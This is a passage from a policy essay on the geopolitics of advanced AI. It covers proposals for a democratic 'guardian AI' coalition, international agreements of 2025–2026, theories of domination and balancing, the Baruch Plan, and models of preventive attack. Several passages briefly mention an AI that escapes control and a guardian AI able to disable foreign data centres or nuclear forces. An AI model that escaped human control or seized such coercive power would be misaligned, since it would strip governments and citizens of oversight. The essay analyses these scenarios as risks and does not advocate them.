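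This comparison makes the entente look slightly better than it should, because the winner of the race might itself become authoritarian. If we take L to be 25 per cent and add the 20 per cent chance, from MacAskill and Hadshar's model, that a democratic leader has authoritarian aims, the total risk from racing is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 40 per cent. That is still slightly below the lower estimate for A. A coalition in which no single leader could act alone would bring the risk back towards 25 per cent, so joint control is more valuable to supporters of the entente than Amodei's proposal suggests.

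The comparison also leaves out Tegmark's own plan, in which neither side builds AGI yet. Countries would develop "tool AI", his term for AI that people can control and that helps with specific goals, such as designing drugs or driving cars. AGI would have to wait until its developers could quantify the risk, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors already do. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they do for aircraft, and could then agree on common ones. If he is right, holding back doesn't leave an authoritarian rival in control of the future, and A is small.

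Self-interest works well for aircraft safety because everyone agrees that crashes are bad and can count them. A government will ban AGI out of self-interest only if it believes that AGI is uncontrollable. One that expects AGI to help it dominate its rivals may build it instead. Tegmark's plan also leaves some countries outside the agreement, since he expects the United States and China to end up "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" into compliance.

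MacAskill's project would improve on the entente in one respect, because its monopoly would end the race among American companies that now gives each of them a reason to hurry. It would not slow the race with China unless China joined or agreed to stop, and its much larger training runs might well speed that race up.

### Good states and bad states

The entente also divides the world into good and bad blocs. Amodei writes of "our worst adversaries" in 2024 and of "regimes that remain committed to repression" in 2026, and Tegmark reports that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". A government in the bad bloc has little reason to help with dangers that threaten everyone, such as an AI that escapes control. Governments that trade with both sides would have to choose between them. The coalition would also judge its own conduct as well as its opponents', although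 the United States is among the countries becoming more autocratic.

Amodei replies that the coalition would be open. It would begin with democracies because they are likely to agree, then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards, and ideally include the whole world. On this view, membership depends on how a state behaves, so any state could qualify.

This is a fair answer for a country like Indonesia or Kenya, which could probably meet the standards without changing who governs it. For China's leaders, the standards might rule out the surveillance and censorship that help keep them in power, so an invitation on those terms would not reassure them. Under MacAskill's plan, by contrast, China could join by buying equity and accepting the limits on training, whatever its political system. He concedes that his group of founders is unrepresentative and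 unjust to most of the world's population, and defends it only as perhaps the one feasible alternative to control by a single country.

The entente protects liberal values inside the coalition but makes it nearly impossible for the coalition's main rival to join. MacAskill's terms make joining easier, but they would let a large autocracy buy votes in a project that he wants democracies to run. It could probably buy too few to change much while the United States holds 52 per cent.

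### A project without Washington

If the United States refuses to share control on any terms, its allies could try to build a model themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford, 2025) proposes this for "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies that can't match the United States or China alone but might develop competitive models together.

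Such countries otherwise have two bad options. If they rely on foreign AI, its owners can restrict the service, steal data or keep the best capabilities for themselves. If they avoid foreign AI, they may fall behind economically and militarily. The cut-off of Mythos seven months after the blueprint appeared illustrates the first danger, though it lasted less than three weeks.

The blueprint makes five arguments that a joint effort could succeed:

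- Pooled computers, including those that members already plan to build, are probably enough to produce a frontier model within a few years.
- Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and an inspiring project might bring some of them home.
- Most training data is already public, and members could combine their specialised data and share the cost of cleaning it.
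- Members could share the early stages of training and then bet on research directions that don't require matching their rivals' scale.
- Industries that can't afford errors want AI that they can control and rely on, and countries with strong data protection and courts are well placed to supply it.

The second argument is weaker than its figure suggests, because a French researcher in California counts among the 87. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, finds that little of the top AI talent works in Europe, that European AI companies get only a small share of global funding, and that electricity costs significantly more than in the United States. The report puts European companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The fifth argument would seem the strongest to me, but it concerns a successful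 business more than a powerful guardian.

Computing power is the hardest resource to pool. In ordinary training, thousands of chips each work on part of the data, then combine their results before taking the next step. They combine results so often that they need extremely fast connections, so companies put them in one place. No single European site can supply enough electricity for the largest runs, and none is likely to soon.

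Distributed training reduces the need for fast connections. In one common method, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then exchange and average the changes. Suppose one exchange takes 160 seconds over a long-distance link and one training step takes 10 seconds. The chips would be busy only 6 per cent of the time if the sites exchanged changes after every step, but 97 per cent if they did so after every 500 steps. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computing.

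Hatz, who also worked on the blueprint, and Andersson Lipcsey think that distributed training could let countries pool both chips and energy. A small group of countries might start, with Sweden contributing low-carbon electricity and researchers, and others contributing more chips or specialised data. But they point out that nobody has yet demonstrated the newest methods at the scale of the largest frontier models. Distributed training also doesn't increase the total number of chips available. Europe has about a tenth of the AI computing power of the United States, and on current plans a large gap will remain through 2030.

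A tenth of the American total might be enough for one frontier model, since several American companies share that total and use much of it to serve customers. Keeping up with later models is harder. If progress depends on many experiments and ever larger training runs, a partnership that puts everything into one model will have little left for the next. Abecassis and colleagues accept that members would probably have to invest significantly more to stay near the frontier.

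A bridge-power project would therefore probably not produce a guardian, which needs a decisive lead over everyone else. It could still give its members a model that no foreign government can switch off, and engineers who know enough to check what American companies tell them. It would also make the threat of an "Airbus for AGI" more believable in negotiations with Washington. But it risks adding another competitor to the race. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey hope that a group of democracies would put trustworthiness ahead of speed, but admit that a partnership isn't safety-minded by default.

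### What governments have signed

No group of governments jointly controls a frontier AI. Their agreements in 2025 and 2026 deal with supply chains, scientific research and oversight.

The largest supply-chain agreement is the US-led Pax Silica, which covers minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026. Five of the first seven (the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Australia) are also among MacAskill's nine founders. The other two were Singapore and Israel.

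In November 2026 ten countries went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that they agreed to treat protecting supply chains as a shared task amid competition with China. The declaration resembles the chip-sharing part of Amodei's coalition but without his condition about repression, since two of the ten signatories are Gulf monarchies. The United States seems to choose partners more for what they can supply than for how they govern.

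The United States and 16 other countries, including Germany, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand, also endorsed the Kyoto Vision in October 2026. It is a statement about science, though it refers to "Super Intelligence". IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) describes its aims as faster discovery, wider access to advanced computing for researchers, and new ways to fund research.

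A different group of governments has asked for oversight. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed it by 22 September. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

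Four of MacAskill's nine proposed founders (Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands) signed this call, but the United States, which would hold 52 per cent of the votes, did not. A joint project would need the United States as well as the governments that want international control, most of which lack frontier models. The United States has the strongest AI industry and has so far preferred agreements that leave its companies in control.

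In November France joined Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands in a declaration on common ways to evaluate frontier models and manage their risks. Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI, also signed the declaration, which the Prime Minister of Canada published as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories plan to publish evaluation results in a standard format and build a shared public collection of tests. This is common regulation at an early stage, and national authorities would still supervise the companies.

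Smaller groups of states are also increasingly cooperating without the United States. The United Kingdom and Norway agreed in November to work together on computing, defence, AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). France and the Netherlands have come closest to the bridge-power idea. The Government of the Netherlands (2026) reported that in September the two countries called for more European action on both developing and gaining access to frontier models, and wanted to discuss it at a European Council meeting on AI.

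## When protection becomes hegemony in the eyes of excluded states

An excluded state may well describe the coalition's protection as hegemony, which is more than superiority or leadership but less than empire.

### Hegemony, empire and leadership

A hegemon can set lasting rules for others without their consent. Superiority only means having more resources. The United States, for example, had the world's largest economy in 1900 but set few rules outside the Americas. A leader sets a direction, but its followers can stop following without punishment. In *Empires* (1986), the political scientist Michael Doyle distinguishes a hegemon, which controls other states' foreign policy, from an empire, which also controls their internal affairs. Sparta led its allies in war but mostly let them run their own cities, while Athens interfered in its allies' domestic politics.

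Even with the narrowest mandate, a guardian AI would enforce a lasting ban on anyone else building a superintelligence. That ban alone would give the coalition hegemony over the most important technology. To enforce it, the AI might search or shut down computers in another country's laboratories. In this field the coalition would act more like an empire, even if it left that country's taxes, schools and elections alone.

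### Freedom under a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit explains why good behaviour might not reassure outsiders. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defines domination as the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that someone else is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to take account of the weaker one's interests and opinions. In *Just Freedom* (2014) he illustrates this with Nora, the wife in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband dotes on her and forbids her very little, but the law of the time lets him forbid almost anything. Pettit considers her unfree because she can do as she likes only while her husband allows it.

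Interference without domination is also possible. Ulysses's sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be released, but they don't dominate him, because he ordered them to do so beforehand. Similarly, a state with a real share of control over a guardian could lose a dispute and remain free.

An excluded state could argue as follows:

1. The guardian can coerce us, and we can't stop it.
2. We have no control over the orders it receives.
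3. The governments that give the orders may come to want something else.
4. So they dominate us, however well the guardian behaves.

Pettit's argument depends on only the first two premises, since Nora would be unfree even if her husband never changed. The third premise matters to anyone who cares mainly about what is likely to happen.

For the excluded rival, the first premise is a forecast, because its nuclear weapons protect it from coercion now and will continue to unless the guardian can defeat them. For the excluded bystander, the premise is already true, because any of several great powers could coerce it now. The guardian would still make the bystander's position worse. A small country can currently turn to one great power when another threatens it, but once the coalition had no equal, it would have no other power to turn to.

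The second premise is nearly the opposite. The rival has no vote, but it can bargain while its missiles work, and the coalition might offer it a good deal to avoid a crisis. The bystander never has much to bargain with. One of the nine members might speak up for it, just as a friend of Nora's might speak to her husband. This influence isn't control, because it depends on the goodwill of those in power.

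The third premise is hard to deny over a long period. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the coalition turns its guardian against outsiders, the chance of this happening within fifty years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. The rival is the more likely target, since politicians in member states can win votes by promising to be tough on it. The bystander faces a greater risk of neglect, for example if the coalition trades away the bystander's interests in a settlement with a larger state.

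Some philosophers, including Matthew Kramer, reject Pettit's starting point. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could easily rule his neighbours but loathes the idea and lives alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the giant takes away little or none of their freedom, because he is so unlikely to interfere. This is a good objection in the giant's case, where the neighbours are judging one person with a settled character. But outsiders would have to judge nine governments that change every few years, so the risk of interference is substantial even on Kramer's way of measuring freedom.

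Thomas Simpson raises a different problem in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). Any large enough group of people could overpower any one person if they acted together, so if the mere capacity to interfere makes someone unfree, nobody is ever free. The same would be true of states, since the nine allies could already combine against the bystander. Pettit can reply that only an agent dominates, and that unorganised states are not yet an agent. This reply may not rescue his whole theory, but it suits this case well, because nine separate governments become an agent by founding the coalition.

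The complaint also depends on whose freedom is at stake. In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit asks for an international order in which states that properly represent their people don't dominate one another. An autocratic rival can't claim that freedom for itself, since it dominates its own citizens. But those citizens would gain nothing if the guardian became a second power over them that they didn't control. A democracy such as Kenya could complain on behalf of both itself and its citizens.

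### Who would resist

We can't predict what a state will do just from its complaints about domination. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), the political scientist Stephen Walt argues that states form alliances against the state that threatens them most, which may not be the strongest. He names four sources of threat: total power, proximity, offensive capability and perceived aggressive intentions. Walt's theory explains why so many countries sided with the United States in the Cold War although the American bloc was much richer than the Soviet one. The Soviet Union was nearer to most of them, had a large army suited to invasion, and looked more aggressive. Walt tested the theory on 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, and found that states balanced against a threat far more often than they bandwagoned, or allied with the threatening state.

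A guardian AI is very powerful, and it makes distance matter much less. Oceans have helped make American power tolerable to countries in Europe and Asia, but an AI that can enter computers anywhere is equally close to every country.

Offensive capability is the hardest factor for the coalition to change. The guardian must be able to find and disable a hidden data centre in a hostile country, and a system that can do that can probably do the same to a missile base. A guardian that only hardened coalition members' networks would alarm outsiders much less, but it couldn't stop anyone from building a rival.

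Outsiders will judge the coalition's intentions differently. The excluded rival will interpret the mandate in light of its past disputes with the coalition's members. A small country on good terms with those members may believe what they tell it, and one on bad terms with the rival may even welcome the guardian because it is more afraid of the rival's army across the border.

On Walt's account, the rival would resist and look for partners. It would probably find them among governments that already fear the coalition, and perhaps among middle powers that value their independence. The bystander would join them only if they had some chance of success, since Walt expects weak states without useful allies to be the most likely to bandwagon. A rival can also resist without going to war, by building up its own AI, refusing inspections, or organising votes at the UN.

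### Why many states might accept it

Other scholars think balancing is much less reliable than Walt's evidence suggests. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the American lead after the Cold War was too large for any state to challenge, and that one that tried to catch up would first alarm its own neighbours. No military alliance against the United States had yet formed. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), Wohlforth and colleagues examined eight international systems outside modern Europe, covering over 2,000 years, and found no general tendency towards balance. Threatened states often failed to combine because each hoped the others would resist the threat for it.

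Some states also join the stronger side because they expect to gain. Randall Schweller calls this "bandwagoning for profit", and points out that Walt looked mainly at states that wanted safety rather than gain. David Lake, in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), describes subordination as a bargain in which a weaker state gives up some independence in return for order and protection. He finds that states subordinate to the United States in this way spend less on defence. The bystander could make a similar bargain with a guardian coalition. It has no AI programme to give up, and it would get protection against engineered pandemics, which it could never provide for itself.

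However, the argument from hopelessness works only once the coalition has a decisive lead. While the coalition is still building the guardian, a rival's missiles and spies remain useful, and the rival knows they may soon be worthless. Wohlforth's theory therefore predicts calm after the coalition gains its lead, but gives little reason to expect it before then. Even states that stop resisting may not have consented. A government that has given up hope of resisting behaves much like one that is content, so a coalition could easily mistake hopelessness for contentment.

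### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs, perhaps nine of them, and offered to put the technology under international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities worldwide, from uranium mines to processing plants. It would license and inspect all other atomic activities and promote peaceful uses. Countries that joined would get access to atomic energy and, eventually, a world without the bomb.

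The order of steps favoured the United States. All parties would first agree on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set punishments for violators. The United States would only then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and hand over everything it knew about how to produce them. Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others couldn't arm. Moscow would have to open its territory to inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs.

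Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, on which he based his plan, had relied mostly on early warning. Critics thought Baruch's addition would antagonise Moscow for little benefit, since punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were.

Andrei Gromyko answered five days later for the Soviet Union. He proposed the reverse order, in which a treaty would first ban atomic weapons and require their destruction within three months, and a control system would follow. He also refused to give up the veto. Soviet officials objected that the Authority would interfere in their economy and that the plan would preserve an American monopoly. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll, which probably made agreement harder. At the end of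 December the Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The vote shows why the veto mattered so much to Moscow. With ten of the twelve members supporting the American position, majority votes would have gone against the Soviet Union almost every time. But a better offer may well have failed too. Stalin had set up a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and his spies had already given him much of the design. Historians infer from this that he wanted his own bomb on almost any terms. Still, his government's stated objections were reasonable, and any Soviet leader who distrusted Washington might have raised them.

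Like the United States under the Baruch Plan, a guardian coalition would hold a monopoly and ask others to disarm first, the feature of that plan Moscow disliked most. The rest of its offer would be worse. Baruch proposed that the Soviet Union join the Authority and that the Americans eventually give up their bombs, whereas the coalition would give an excluded rival no seat and would keep its guardian. Moscow could also refuse safely, because a few bombs didn't allow the United States to dominate a country with the largest army in Europe, and the Soviets could catch up within three years. A rival that refuses a guardian may never catch up, so it has stronger reasons than Moscow had both to accept a decent offer and to fight a bad one.

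### How China has responded to American-led groupings

No government has yet had to respond to a guardian. The closest evidence is China's official response to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain pact, which was mild at first. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on December 12, 2025*, Guo asked the parties to respect market principles and fair competition and to keep supply chains stable. Beijing objected more sharply over Taiwan. Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan Affairs Office* reports that a Chinese spokesperson later that month condemned the United States for giving supporters of Taiwanese independence a platform at the pact's first summit.

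By the summer of 2026 the objections were about AI itself. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China opposed ideological dividing lines and "technological blockade" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*). The next day Xi Jinping called on countries to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2026).

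In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI. According to China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026), the letter warned that countries that also joined Beijing's framework would lose their place in the American-led coalition. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian replied that all countries could choose their own partners and that China firmly opposed "forcing countries to take sides" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on August 19, 2026*).

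The San Francisco Declaration followed in November. The ministry responded that AI belongs to all humanity and shouldn't be a matter of closed "small circles", according to the state newspaper commentary *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势* (roughly, "The San Francisco Declaration can't hold back open cooperation on AI") (张, 2026).

These stated objections are mostly about access to technology and the freedom to choose partners. Xi's remark about security comes closest to the fear that one side will use AI to dominate the other, but he didn't express that fear explicitly. Chinese leaders may still have it, since a government rarely gains by announcing that it may soon be defenceless.

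China also has unstated motives. It trails the leaders in AI and its best models are open-weight, so it benefits from a world that shares technology openly. It has also founded its own grouping.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists WAICO's aims as international cooperation and developing AI to benefit all humanity. Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that it had 38 members by mid-August. China had ratified the agreement by November,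 according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

Beijing presents WAICO as a way to meet the needs of developing countries. At the launch, Xi promised them 5,000 AI training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Caixin Global (2026) notes that WAICO sits outside the UN system and interprets it as showing an ambition to lead on global standards. Lin denies that China seeks hegemony anywhere. Both accounts may be partly true, and the ambition doesn't make the complaint about American groupings false.

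Nothing published about WAICO suggests that it has any power to coerce, so it is not a guardian coalition. But it gives its members a seat, which Pettit's argument would lead excluded states to ask for. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the same demand at the launch, saying that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

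### Countries that refuse to choose

Most non-aligned states have so far avoided taking sides. Indonesia joined WAICO as a founding member, but its government insists it will work with both China and the US, Indra and Tasyarani report in *Indonesia walks AI tightrope between China, US* (2026). It can expect benefits such as training, infrastructure and a bigger role in governing AI. Joining was also a risk, because a recent trade agreement obliges Indonesia to consult Washington before entering digital trade pacts that could harm American interests, as Yuniar explains in *Indonesia’s AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* (2026).

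Kazakhstan went further and joined both groupings within three weeks. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, an October 2026 commentary from a British defence institute, adds the more practical reason that the country needs technology from both superpowers. Its two national supercomputers run on American chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence, so the government has already experienced dependence on another state's permission. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* cites reports that Kazakhstan has since come under pressure to choose between the two groupings.

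Political scientists call this behaviour hedging, as distinct from balancing or bandwagoning. It makes sense as long as both powers have something to offer and neither can punish a country severely for dealing with the other. Zhang's commentary cites a September report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found that many middle powers take part in several AI arrangements without picking a side. Zhang welcomes this as a setback for Washington, but it is equally awkward for Beijing, since these countries haven't joined a Chinese bloc against the United States either.

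If one coalition controlled a guardian AI, states like Indonesia and Kazakhstan would find it harder to hedge, because only one side would be worth joining. They could accept whatever terms the coalition offered, or help its rival while that still made a difference. Their present conduct suggests that most would wait as long as they could, and that a coalition that demanded an early choice, as the draft American letter did, would push some of them towards its rival.

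## When an excluded state would attack first

An excluded rival might attack the project before the engineers finish if it expects the guardian AI to disarm it within two years. Hedging suits Indonesia and Kazakhstan because both great powers will still want their cooperation next year, but the rival has no such assurance.

An excluded state that attacked first would be launching a preventive attack, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be much weaker later. A pre-emptive attack responds to an enemy who seems about to strike. Karl Mueller, a political scientist, explains the difference in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. Pre-emption may be legal, but preventive war usually isn't.

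A strike on the guardian would be pre-emptive if the nine founding members had finished building it and the rival learned that it would target the rival's missiles next week. The same strike would be preventive if the guardian were still in training and nobody had threatened anyone. Besides missile strikes, Mueller counts cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers as forms of attack. The targets could include chip factories and power stations as well as data centres.

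### Why a promise may be worthless

War destroys lives and property, so two governments could nearly always find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on one. Sometimes each side hides its real strength and determination. In other cases they face a commitment problem, in which one government doesn't trust the other's promise because the other will later be able, and may want, to break it.

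Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a duel. Both would gain from agreeing to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can rely on the agreement. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep one another honest by repaying betrayal with betrayal, but here the first betrayal kills the victim. A country that had lost its nuclear weapons and its AI programme to a guardian would find it almost as hard to punish a broken promise.

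*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that much the same commitment problem causes both pre-emptive and preventive war. Suppose two states share a benefit that arrives every year, such as influence over a region, and one of them is rising. The declining state could fight now and secure a share before it grows weaker. To prevent this, the rising state must offer at least as much as the declining state could expect to win by fighting. It can hand over all of this year's benefit, but for later years it can't credibly offer more than what would be left after it took everything it could then win by force. If power shifts far enough and fast enough, these offers add up to too little, and the declining state attacks.

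In this account, an attack can happen even if no state is aggressive or deceitful. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, points out that the rising state would like to give a guarantee and the declining state would like to accept it, but both know it would be worthless once the balance of power had changed. Better information might not prevent an attack. Powell argues that Britain fought Germany as it grew more confident that it could not satisfy Germany. Similarly, spies who gave the excluded state an accurate picture of the guardian might bring an attack closer.

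### A condition for attacking

A simplified version of Powell's argument shows how the main considerations fit together. An excluded state does better by attacking when

p(1 + F) − c > x + F × s

The left side is the value of attacking and the right side is the value of waiting. The whole benefit in dispute is worth 1 in the current year. The other terms are:

- p, the chance that the strike succeeds, in which case the attacker gets the whole benefit from now on
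- F, the weight of all future years compared with this one
- c, the cost of attacking, including retaliation
- x, what the coalition offers the state now
- s, the share of later benefits that the state can count on, whatever anyone has promised

If a government values each year at nine-tenths of the year before, F is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which sums to 9. Suppose the excluded rival thinks its strike has an even chance of success (p = 0.5) and expects losses worth 1 from it. The coalition offers it everything this year (x = 1), but once the guardian is running, the rival can rely on only a twentieth of each year's benefit (s = 0.05). Attacking is worth 0.5 × (1 + 9) − 1, or 4. Waiting is worth 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45, so the rival attacks despite the most generous immediate offer possible.

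Changing any one of three numbers reverses the choice:

| Change | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1.45 | Attack |
| Success less likely (p = 0.15) | 0.5 | 1.45 | Wait |
| Attack more costly (c = 4) | 1 | 1.45 | Wait |
| Larger secure share (s = 0.35) | 4 | 4.15 | Wait |

These changes correspond closely to Mueller's three ways for governments to prevent an attack, which are protecting their AI projects, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the other side. In the example, p would have to fall below about 0.25, c rise above 3.55, or s exceed a third. Credible guarantees could raise s, but a third of all future benefits is a lot for a dominant coalition to guarantee.

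Protection is weaker than it looks when a state would lose almost nothing by attacking. Mueller notes that such a state has little reason to hold back, even if the attack will probably fail. With p at 0.15 and c at 0, attacking is worth 1.5, slightly more than waiting. For an untraceable cyberattack, c might be close to 0.

The threat of retaliation against its own data centres may not deter a state that is losing the AI race. Mueller compares the exchange to giving up a rook for a queen, because the state would lose a programme that was about to become irrelevant while the coalition would lose its guardian.

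The threat of nuclear war can deter an attack. Suppose that the rival's leaders regard nuclear war as a loss of 40, four times the value of everything in dispute. A 10 per cent risk of it then lowers the value of attacking by 4, to zero. But leaders who expect the guardian to destroy their state may think that waiting is just as dangerous. A negative s represents this belief. When s is −1, waiting has a value of −8, and the nuclear risk no longer deters them.

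The excluded bystander has almost no chance of stopping the project, so it has no reason to attack even if s is zero.

### What the condition leaves out

The condition assumes that success is total and permanent, but a strike on data centres would probably only restore the earlier balance for a while. If success gave the rival half the benefit, attacking would be worth 1.5, barely more than waiting. If success gave it the full benefit, but only until the coalition rebuilt, the strike would have to delay the coalition by about six years to be worthwhile. Few attacks on an AI project could cause that long a delay, because the coalition could keep copies of the model weights elsewhere and its researchers would remember what they had learned.

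It also assumes that both sides know the numbers. Fearon describes a case in which one side didn't. When Japan went to war with Russia in 1904, its chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Russian leaders saw no need to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because they thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese couldn't correct them by explaining how they planned to win, because that would have made the plan less likely to work. A rival with secret access to the coalition's computers would have the same difficulty. The coalition might put p at 0.15 and feel safe, when the rival knows that it is 0.5.

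Between waiting and bombing, governments can steal the technology, speed up their own programme or disrupt the other side's training runs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats the threat of sabotage as the basis of a stable policy. The coalition can also react, for example by slowing down or striking first. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the American-Chinese race as a series of games and finds that the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes it less stable. However, when Root adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or AI with the wrong goals, they may have reason to cooperate.

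### The coalition as the attacker

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, RAND, 2025) is the most direct study of the question. It examines whether AGI could lead states to go to war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to rivals. The study uses four variables, which the newsletter Import AI quotes from a later version: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well different preventive strategies would work, the costs of those strategies, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The second and third correspond to p and c in the condition above. The first and fourth mostly affect s, because a state that expects a large shift and a hostile rival will expect little for itself later.

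Burdette and Demelash apply these variables to three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for whoever develops it first. A state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches much the same conclusions about preventive "attacks" rather than wars, a broader category that would include strikes short of war.

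The leader is in a better position to attack than the state that is behind, although it has less to fear. It knows that AGI works, while others have to guess. It can also use AGI to plan the attack, and the target may be too weak to hit back. Suppose that the full benefit of AGI is worth 10 to the coalition, with 1 of that coming this year. Its guardian has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the rival's programme, and attacking would reduce the coalition's benefit by 0.5. Attacking is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.5, or 8.5. If the coalition waits, it keeps everything this year, but the rival catches up and takes half the benefit from next year on, so waiting is worth 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. The coalition would gain by attacking even if it could live comfortably with an equal.

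A guardian coalition may be especially likely to launch preventive attacks. Stopping anyone from building a dangerous rival is half of the guardian's job, so the founders would have agreed to such attacks before the guardian existed. Each attack could look like routine enforcement. The attacks might be very mild, perhaps no more than making a data centre fail repeatedly, but the targeted state would probably still call them attacks, with good reason. Several governments would have to approve them unless the rules left the decision to the AI.

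The finding should therefore worry a rival that doesn't yet face a guardian. If the coalition is likely to attack once it has a monopoly, the rival can expect a worse outcome from waiting, so it has more reason to attack beforehand. Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that an early attack is less likely depends on the practical difficulties outweighing this fear.

### Would nuclear weapons still protect the rival?

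The fear depends on the guardian being able to defeat a nuclear deterrent. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that countermeasures would prevent this. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers in the air and hidden stores of warheads all at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions.

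If a country has 100 weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance that none survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37 per cent, assuming each attack succeeds or fails independently. A single breakthrough, such as a way into the control system, might disable all the weapons together. Fearon would guard against this by cutting control systems off from outside networks more rigorously.

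Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't be enough, because warheads can be delivered in other ways. A threatened state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities or release underwater drones near ports. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, countries could move them into large lakes, such as Baikal or Superior, where enemy ships can't hunt them.

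Fearon says that nuclear weapons turned a serious conflict between great powers from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its bombs make it very dangerous to invade. A coalition that AI had made a hundred times richer would still face that danger if it invaded a nuclear-armed state.

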